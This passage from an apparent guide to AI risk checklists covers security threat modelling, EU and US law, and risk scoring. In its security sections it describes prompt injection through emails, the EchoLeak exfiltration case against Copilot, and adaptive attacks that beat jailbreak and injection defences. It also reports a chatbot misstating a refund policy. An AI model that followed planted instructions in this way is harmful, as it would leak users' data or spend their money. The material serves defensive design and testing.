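A checklist of security weaknesses can draw on existing resources. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on predictive and generative AI. OWASP (2026) publishes a Top 10 for applications that use large language models (LLMs), and OWASP (2025) covers agents that act through tools in a separate Top 10. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a database of attackers' methods.

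| List | How it is organised | What it is for | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | By type of AI, then the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge | Shared terms, and a framework for a threat model | Editions in 2024 and March 2025; further updates planned |
| OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications | Ten ranked risks with defences | Deciding what to fix first in a product | Third version in August 2026 |
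| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | Ten risks, such as hijacked goals and misused tools | Reviewing what an agent can do and whose credentials it uses | First version in December 2025 |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, each with specific techniques | Planning test attacks and analysing incidents | Monthly |

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy reveals restricted information. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which users get around restrictions on harmful outputs. For each goal, a team can ask which of its attackers could achieve it.

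ATLAS is more specific and gives each technique a maturity label: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains the recent switch to monthly releases and reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of one collaborative project. A company that copied its security questions from ATLAS two years ago would be missing much of the material on agents.

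OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system too many permissions and too much freedom to act. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the other seven in order: compromised suppliers, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, leaks of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Unbounded consumption means that attackers can run up costs or block other users because nothing limits their requests. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical form in which many systems store documents for a model to search. Misinformation often involves no attacker, so it also belongs with the reliability tests.

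Earlier versions of this list relied on expert votes. For the new one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to prevent it, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in. Expert votes and incident records matched more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. A team with little time should probably start with permissions, which it can usually change itself.

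### An assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose that an online shop wants a language model to read customers' emails, look up their orders, reply and issue refunds. In the first design, the assistant can search all orders, refund any amount and write to any address. The security team draws up this threat model:

| Who | What they can reach | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an email account | The inbox and the replies | Other customers' details; to disrupt the service |
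| A customer | The same, plus their own orders | To keep the goods and get the money back |
| An employee | The assistant's instructions, the refund rules and the logs | Refunds for friends |
| Someone who has broken into the model supplier | The model and its updates | Access to many companies at once |

The team then asks:

- Which text from outsiders reaches the model? Emails and attachments do, but so do product reviews, because the assistant searches the shop's website for answers.
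- How much could the shop lose if a stranger chose every action? If 30,000 recent orders are still refundable, at an average of 60 euros, the answer is 1.8 million euros.
- What enforces the refund limit? In the first design, the only limit is a sentence in the assistant's instructions, which an email might persuade the model to ignore.
- Whose data can the assistant see while it answers one customer?
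- Who can switch off refunds at two in the morning, and how long does it take?

These answers lead to a new design. One model reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. This model has no access to payments. Ordinary software then checks that the customer has logged in, that the order is theirs and that the shop has not already refunded it. It pays refunds of up to 50 euros, only to the original payment method, and stops at a total of 2,000 euros a day across all customers. Staff decide everything else. A second model writes the reply from the approved facts, and the mail software sends it only to the address on the customer's account. NIST describes both main ideas, giving separate models different permissions and letting them handle untrusted material only through well-defined interfaces.

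With the daily limit, if an attacker defeats every other safeguard on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, the shop loses at most 6,000 euros over the three days. The limit creates a smaller problem, because an attacker could use it up on purpose and leave honest customers waiting for staff. The shop can reduce this risk by also limiting refunds per customer. It still has to check that staff read the cases they approve.

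Engineers test a copy of the system that has invented customers and no real money. They first bypass the models and send requests directly to the payment software for a 500-euro refund, a second refund on the same order and a refund on someone else's order. The software should reject all three. These tests are the most informative because they show what happens if an attacker controls the models completely.

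Next, the engineers send emails with planted instructions that have a harmless goal, such as a one-euro refund. They could take ideas from AgentDojo, a published set of tests for this kind of attack on agents, which NIST mentions. They should record how often the model followed the instructions and how often a refund went through. If the model fills in a false reason in 6 of 200 cases and the payment software refuses 4 of them, the team has to decide whether the other 2 are acceptable. They also need to test genuine emails, since a filter that blocks every attack is of little use if it also blocks a third of real complaints.

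Some losses will remain. A customer can falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, and neither the model nor the payment software will detect the lie. Human staff face this kind of ordinary fraud too, and the shop can use the same checks as before, such as delivery records.

### Would a checklist have caught EchoLeak?

In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the fault and said that no customers had suffered harm. OWASP uses EchoLeak as its example of a hijacked agent, the first entry on its list of agent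 risks.

The expert group's 2020 list, ALTAI, does not mention prompt injection, so only its general question about red-teaming would have helped. The later UK toolkit includes a question about new ways the organisation is vulnerable to attack, but this would probably bring up prompt injection only if someone in the room already knew about it. A more specific question would have worked better, such as whether text from an outsider can reach the model while it has access to private data and a way to send information out. Anyone with a diagram of the system can answer this before running any tests.

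The danger in this case was on record before the event. NIST's March 2025 edition draws on earlier research to describe how a model in an email program could receive instructions to forward messages to an attacker. A team that worked through that edition would have read about a very similar scenario. It might still have released the product, because an email assistant has to read messages from strangers. The useful follow-up would have been to examine every route by which information could leave.

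### What a "yes" is worth

Many security questions are about whether the organisation has a policy, but a policy may exist only on paper. The shop's first design had a written refund limit, but nothing enforced it. An assessor should ask to see the setting in the payment software and a log entry showing that the software refused a request. OWASP recently took over an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcing rules while an agent is running.

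Huang and colleagues propose replacing narrative answers with evidence from specified files, such as scan reports and deployment settings. An assessor inspects these files and scores each protective measure from 0 to 3. A program then calculates how feasible each ATLAS technique is against the system, also from 0 to 3. They tried this on five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if selected measures had the top score. For KServe, a program for running models, the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from 2 to 9, and the overall risk index fell from 198 to 184. The worst-case risk did not change in any of the projects, because other measures were still missing.

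This is a better record than a list of ticked boxes, and it shows which gap keeps the worst case high. The before-and-after figures show that the calculated scores change when stronger measures are in place, but nobody attacked the projects to see whether they had become safer. Huang and colleagues state that their scores are not probabilities and do not predict incidents. People still choose the scoring rules, and two assessors may interpret the same file differently.

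The UK toolkit asks whether the team has adequately tested its models for vulnerabilities before deployment. A team could say yes after trying a public list of attacks for an afternoon, or after specialists had spent a month on the system. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists, includes 86 "threat cards" from the PLOT4ai project, and the card on penetration testing warns that the work can take weeks, including time to agree its scope and retest after fixes. The answer to the toolkit's question should therefore state who attacked the system, for how long, what they knew about its defences, which version they attacked and which attacks succeeded.

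Even a thorough test covers only the attacks that the testers tried, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence will stop new attacks. A defence may stop every attack in a published collection because its developers built it with that collection in mind. Real attackers can study the defence and change their approach, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions).

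NIST's March 2025 review found that current models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection despite a growing number of proposed defences. Many products use a second model to spot malicious text, but attackers can fool that model too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. NIST also cautions that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck will find. In 2026, OWASP still advised designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its outputs can go.

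Filters still help because they stop careless attackers and make others work harder. But small failure rates add up when attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99.5% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 500 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. The shop can limit how many emails it processes from one sender and alert staff after repeated suspicious messages, so they may be able to step in before the attacker succeeds.

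As with performance tests, the team should repeat its attacks when the model changes, when the assistant's tools or permissions change, or when a new technique appears that fits the threat model. Adding a single tool can invalidate an old result, even if the model and its filter stay the same. For example, if the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, an attacker whose email could once have gained them 50 euros might be able to redirect a 900-euro laptop.

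## Checking legal exposure

If an attacker does redirect that laptop, somebody has to bear the 900 euros. The loss might fall on the shop, the customer or the model's supplier, depending on their contracts and on consumer law. Engineers can't settle this with a test, and a lawyer can't settle it without knowing what the system does. The legal part of a checklist therefore starts with facts that the team can supply:

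1. Where do people use the system or its output? This decides whose laws apply. The EU AI Act binds companies outside the EU too, if somebody uses their system's output inside it.
2. What is the organisation's role? Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.
3. What decision does the system affect, and for whom?
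4. Whose data did the developers use, and whose data will the system process?
5. Who pays if it fails?

For the three invented systems from earlier sections, all in the EU, the answers might look like this:

| | Bank's loan model | Grant-screening model | Shop's refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Deployer, because it bought the model | Provider and deployer, because it built the model | Provider and deployer, because it built the assistant on another firm's model |
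| Decision | Whether a person gets a loan | Whether a firm's grant has to wait for a check | Refunds of up to 50 euros |
| Data | Past borrowers and new applicants | Firms and their owners | Customers |
| Who pays first | The bank, which may recover some costs from its supplier | The agency | The shop |
| Class under the AI Act | High-risk | Probably not high-risk | Not high-risk, but customers must know they are dealing with AI |

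A buyer can become a provider without noticing. If the bank bought a general text model to sort letters and then used it to score loan applicants, it would take on the provider's duties because it changed the model's purpose to a high-risk one. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

### How the AI Act classes a system

A team should first check whether its system is banned. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ninth prohibition, which took effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, it also covers systems made for other purposes if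 they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The seller of an ordinary image generator therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, including against common attempts to bypass them.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by product safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A model that stops lift doors from closing on someone would count, but a model in the same lift that only predicts demand to shorten the wait would not.

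A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A listed system can be exempt if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents by type. The provider has to document why it thinks the exemption applies. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

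In both cases the class depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An assessor should read all three together to check for contradictions. For example, a provider might call its product "decision support" in the manual but promise "automatic rejection of unsuitable candidates" in its advertising.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object that the Act sorts systems by broad area of application and has no clear method for judging the risk in a concrete situation. They want assessors to build scenarios that combine the source of harm, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available responses. They were criticising a 2023 draft, and the exemption for minor tasks meets part of the objection, but the rest still applies to the grant model. Annex III covers public bodies' decisions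 about essential benefits for individuals, so the grant model, which screens companies, is probably outside the list, even if a wrong rejection would close a small firm. A team should record the legal class and its own estimate of harm separately.

### What a high-risk provider has to show

The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems correspond closely to the technical areas of a risk checklist:

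| Area | Duty | Evidence an assessor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose (Article 10); appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions (Article 15) | Counts of the conditions the data cover, external validation, results by subgroup |
| Explanation | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output (Article 13); effective human oversight (Article 14) | Instructions that name known weaknesses; a trial of whether staff overrule wrong outputs |
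| Security | Resistance to attacks such as data poisoning and altered inputs (Article 15) | The threat model, and a record of who attacked the system and what succeeded |

The provider also needs a risk management process, technical documentation, automatic logs and a quality management system. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and users of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

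The Act gives no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently" representative data, so a provider has to choose its own thresholds and defend them. This is easier if it chose them before testing.

For most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They check their quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration, register the system and attach the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, though authorities can investigate it afterwards. A bank should therefore ask for the test results even if a loan model has the CE mark.

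A notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state, carries out outside assessments. It reviews the provider's quality system and technical file, can demand access to the data and run its own tests, and can refuse a certificate. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment that product law already requires. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied official standards for the technical requirements, in which case they may assess the systems themselves.

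An outside assessment is stronger evidence because the assessor did not build the system. However, companies pay the notified bodies that assess them, and those bodies also have no numerical limits to apply.

### Later deadlines and a first standard

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems and from **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

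A bank that installs a loan model in 2027 may therefore start without these duties, but they will apply if the model's design later changes significantly. The delay doesn't affect data protection or discrimination law, and collecting evidence is harder years after building the model.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into procedures and measurements. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had been cited and the rest were still in development.

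That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October through the Commission's decision. A provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reports, and to make clear who is responsible for them.

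The presumption doesn't cover the system's accuracy, transparency or security. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier can meet the standard and still sell a weak model. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write these standards, describes the standard as applying to every sector and belonging to a wider set. Meeting it doesn't make self-assessment available for biometric systems, because that depends on standards for the technical requirements. The system also still needs a conformity assessment.

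Only one harmonised standard currently exists, so a supplier's statement that "we comply with the harmonised standards" is too vague. A checklist should require the supplier to name the standard used and the article of the Act it covers.

### Who writes the standards

Companies, researchers and other interested parties write these standards in a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe the resulting dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to delegate detailed technical rules but needs to keep control of them because they are politically sensitive.

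In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make sure consultants name their clients. It also wanted public access to the committee's minutes and working documents.

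The European Commission replied in February 2026 that drafting standards is a private, consensus-based activity and that it may not interfere with the technical content. As safeguards, it said that seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote, that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that it decides whether to cite each finished standard. Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. But according to the same reply, when the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations, the responsible department said it had no documents showing them.

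EU courts have treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, notes that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

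The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission subjects the standards to meaningful review. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly by early December.

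The criticism is therefore stronger on secrecy than on lack of control. Secrecy matters to assessors because a standard has to settle contested questions, such as how much evidence of fairness is enough. If outsiders can't see who argued for which answer, they have less reason to believe the standard reflects neutral expertise.

### Personal data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to most systems that process data about people. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for them. This includes systematic, extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so the bank needs one for its loan model. The assessment has four required parts:

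- a description of the processing and its purpose
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned against those risks

Technical checklists most often lack the second part. A model may predict slightly better with five years of an applicant's card payments, but the bank still has to justify using such revealing data for a small gain. If a high risk remains after all measures to reduce it, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

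The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid the rules on automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A checklist should therefore cover whether staff have the authority to overrule the output, how often they do so, and how long they spend on each case.

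People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but supplying a complicated formula would not. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it has to disclose it to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy.

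This is a demanding test for post-hoc explanations, which may not match the model. A bank that can't identify which facts lowered a score may be unable to answer a lawful request, even if the score is accurate. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a list of input scores would probably not be enough.

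### Discrimination and copyright

A model can discriminate unlawfully even if nobody intended it and the developers removed sex and ethnicity from the data. Under European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

A first check is to compare selection rates between groups. Suppose a recruitment model shortlists 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, and American employers have long used a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 80% suggests a problem. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The ratio shows the team where it needs a justification, but it doesn't decide the legal question. The employer may be able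 to justify the difference, and a difference can be unlawful even when the ratio is above 80%.

Opacity makes such a case harder to defend. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish pay dispute, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. An employer that can't explain its model could similarly have to prove that the model doesn't discriminate.

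Testing for bias can raise a data protection problem, because comparing results by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data for this purpose. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. The European Union cites risk scoring of applications for public permits and licences as an example of why this was needed. The agency with the grant model could now use the permission too.

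Copyright exposure depends on whether the developers obtained and used the training material lawfully, and whether the system can reproduce protected works. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In the same year, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which its models had memorised and could output in response to simple prompts. A buyer can rarely inspect the training data, so it should ask the supplier to promise to cover copyright claims, and check what the promise excludes. The buyer can test whether the system reproduces protected works by prompting it for well-known texts.

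### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market **after 9 December 2026**, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover a refused loan or a delayed grant. It is less clear whether it covers harmful advice, because it doesn't treat information alone as a product. If a chatbot includes nuts in a recipe for an allergic guest, a court would have to decide whether the software was defective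 or only the information was wrong.

The technical records matter because a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Such rules could include the AI Act's accuracy and security requirements. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale, so the checklist should say who will supply security updates and for how long.

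### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Colorado came closest at state level with a 2024 law that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Companies could defend themselves in part by showing that they had followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state delayed the law and, as Dhiman notes, repealed and replaced it in 2026 before companies had tested that defence in court, so a checklist that still cites the 2024 law is out of date.

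Other state and local laws remain, such as New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, has a defence similar to Colorado's. It is available to companies that discover a violation through their own testing or review and substantially comply with the NIST framework or a similar one.

General laws on discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI systems. Federal credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, even if the lender uses a complicated model. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped pursuing cases based on unequal effects without intent, but states and individuals can still bring them where statutes allow. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that it failed to test its underwriting models for unfair results.

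Consumer law can also apply to careless deployment. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company had not tested its accuracy before using it. Checklist questions about external validation and false positives would have covered both alleged failures.

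### Three cases

**Moffatt v. Air Canada.** In 2022 a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the website gave the correct rule, that he could not. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is final but doesn't bind other courts. It bears on the question of who pays. A useful follow-up question for the shop is whether anyone has compared its assistant's answers with its refund policy.

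*Mobley v. Workday* concerns an organisation's role as a supplier of recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but suppliers and their customers may both face such claims.

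The third case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbots intensively. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the mother's claims and was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The relevant checklist question is who the system affects, and in particular whether vulnerable people will foreseeably use it in ways its makers did not plan.

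### How records help and hurt a defence

A company accused of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, can use a dated checklist with test results to show that it looked for the danger and acted on what it found. This record is much more convincing than a manager's memory three years later. In a discrimination case, the company can use it to show that it compared alternatives before choosing a model. Data protection authorities also consider an organisation's precautions when they set a fine. A checklist helps least with product liability, which does not depend on whether the company took care, though the test results may still show that the product was not defective.

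The same document can prove that the company knew about a problem. Suppose an assessor at the bank writes in March, "Refuses applicants over 60 twice as often, cause unknown," and the bank launches the system in April without anyone following up on the entry. An applicant who sues no longer has to argue that the bank could have foreseen the problem. Because of the entry, a court or regulator may also treat the mistake as knowing rather than excusable, which can mean a higher fine in Europe or punitive damages in some American cases.

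Suppose the bank investigates and finds that the model uses the number of years until retirement. The engineers remove that input and test again. The gap shrinks from double to 1.1 times, and a named director records why the bank accepts the remaining gap. A court might still disagree with the director, but the bank can show what it decided and why. Every open risk in a checklist therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a recorded decision, and a serious risk should block release until somebody has made that decision.

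Some teams respond to this danger by writing less down. That is poor protection, because the AI Act and the GDPR both require records, and missing evidence can count against a manufacturer under the new product liability rules. American companies sometimes have lawyers commission the assessment so that it stays confidential. This can protect legal advice, but usually not the underlying facts. A company that wants to use the assessment to show it took care will generally have to disclose it.

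## Scoring the risks and deciding on release

By now the team may have a list of thirty problems, from a gap in the training data to an unclear clause in the supplier's contract. It probably can't fix them all before launch, so somebody has to decide which matter most and whether the rest are tolerable. To help with this, teams often use a risk score, a number that combines how likely a problem is with how much harm it would do.

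### Likelihood times impact

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has a typical version. The team multiplies its ratings for likelihood and impact, which both run from 1 to 5. The guidance defines the levels with figures, including these:

| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss | Delay for people using the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | 1 to 4 hours |
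| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | 4 to 8 hours |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | 8 to 24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

Suppose a British department adopts the grant model and estimates a 30% chance of losing £300,000 because the model misses more fraud than it did in testing. The likelihood is 3 and the impact is 4, so the score is 12.

Some of the figures need adapting. A delay of 25 hours is rated "catastrophic", the same as a loss of over £1 million, even if it affects very few people. One extra day would hardly matter for a grant that normally takes six weeks.

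A single event can also have several kinds of impact, and the guidance lets teams either weight them or use the highest. If the missed fraud cost only £30,000 (level 2) but badly damaged public trust (level 5), equal weights would give an impact of 3.5 and a score of 10.5, while using the highest would give a score of 15. A team should use the same method for every risk, because otherwise it can pick whichever makes each risk look smaller.

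The next step is to compare the risk with the organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk it will take in return for benefits. The toolkit has five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) for each of its nine risk categories, and recommends that the departmental board approve the choice. According to the guidance, defining the appetite is the hardest part of the exercise. This may be because the levels are easy to confuse. In the sample wording for security, a "cautious" department accepts "limited" risks while an "open" one shows "cautious acceptance", and managers could easily read these the other way round.

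The guidance doesn't specify which scores fit which risk appetite, so a department still has to decide whether a score of 12 is too high. It could decide, for instance, that any score above 8 needs treatment and any score above 15 blocks release. As with performance thresholds, the department should set these limits before anyone scores the system.

There are four ways to treat a risk. For the shop's refund assistant, they might look like this:

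- **Avoid it.** Staff issue all refunds, and the assistant only answers questions.
- **Limit it.** The payment software caps each refund and the daily total.
- **Transfer it.** An insurer or the model's supplier agrees to cover some of the losses.
- **Accept it.** The shop puts up with occasional false refunds of up to 50 euros.

Under the toolkit, a company can also transfer risk by warning users that they rely on the output at their own risk. The warning doesn't make the system more accurate, and it moves the loss to people who may be less able to prevent it. After the Air Canada case, a company should not count on such a warning to protect it either. The guidance more helpfully points out that teams often overlook a response plan, even though a quick response can greatly reduce the damage.

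### How the score can mislead

Ranking risks by their score on the toolkit's scale can put a smaller expected loss (the probability multiplied by the amount) ahead of a larger one. A 19% chance of losing £10 million has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, so it scores 10. A 51% chance of losing £150,000 has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, so it scores 12. A team that works down the list by score would deal with the second risk first, even though its expected loss is £76,500, compared with £1.9 million for the first.

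The problem would remain even if the first loss were only £1 million, the bottom of level 5. The expected loss would then be £190,000, while the second expected loss could not exceed £102,000, because level 3 ends at £200,000.

Risks with equal scores can differ even more in expected loss. A 90% chance of losing £5,000 scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a 4% chance of losing £10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5. The expected losses are £4,500 and £400,000.

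This happens because multiplying the ratings treats them as amounts, when they are only ranks. On this scale, an impact of 5 means a loss at least a hundred times as large as an impact of 1, but the multiplication counts it as only five times as large. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so a loss of £1.1 million and one of £100 million get the same rating.

The bands also make the score jump. If the estimated chance of a level 5 impact rises from 19% to 21%, the score goes from 10 to 15, but a further rise to 49% leaves it at 15.

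The likelihood rating also depends on the time period, which the toolkit's table doesn't specify. A fault with a 6% chance of occurring each month is "unlikely" (a rating of 2) over one month. Over a year, the chance of it occurring at least once is 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%, which makes the same fault "likely" (a rating of 4).

A team under pressure can also lower a score by splitting a risk. One failure that would cost £540,000 has an impact of 4. If the team instead enters it as three regional failures of £180,000, each has an impact of 3, even if the same fault would cause all three at once.

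The score can still separate a risk rated 2 from one rated 20, which helps a team with thirty risks decide which to address first. The team should keep the estimated probability and loss next to each score, state the period those estimates cover, and review every risk with an impact of 5 separately, however unlikely it seems.

### Deciding by total score

Some organisations go further and add up points for the whole system. Canadian federal departments have to do this for automated decision systems, using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures against risk, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the attainable points for its measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

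| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

The total determines how much the department has to do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how far people must take part in decisions, but it doesn't directly approve or reject a system. This is a sensible use of a rough number, because a small error in the score leads to somewhat too much or too little scrutiny rather than to a wrong decision about release.

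Departments also have to publish the results. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 published assessments, almost half of them from the immigration department. They were one immigration lawyer's main public source of information about systems that affected his clients. When a score is published with all its answers, outsiders have something specific to challenge.

The scoring has a weak point at the 80% mark, where a single point decides the whole deduction. If all 77 points are attainable, a department with 61 points for its measures gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full 15%. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is in level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it in level II. A department just below the mark therefore has a reason to add whichever safeguard earns a point most easily, even if another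 would protect people better.

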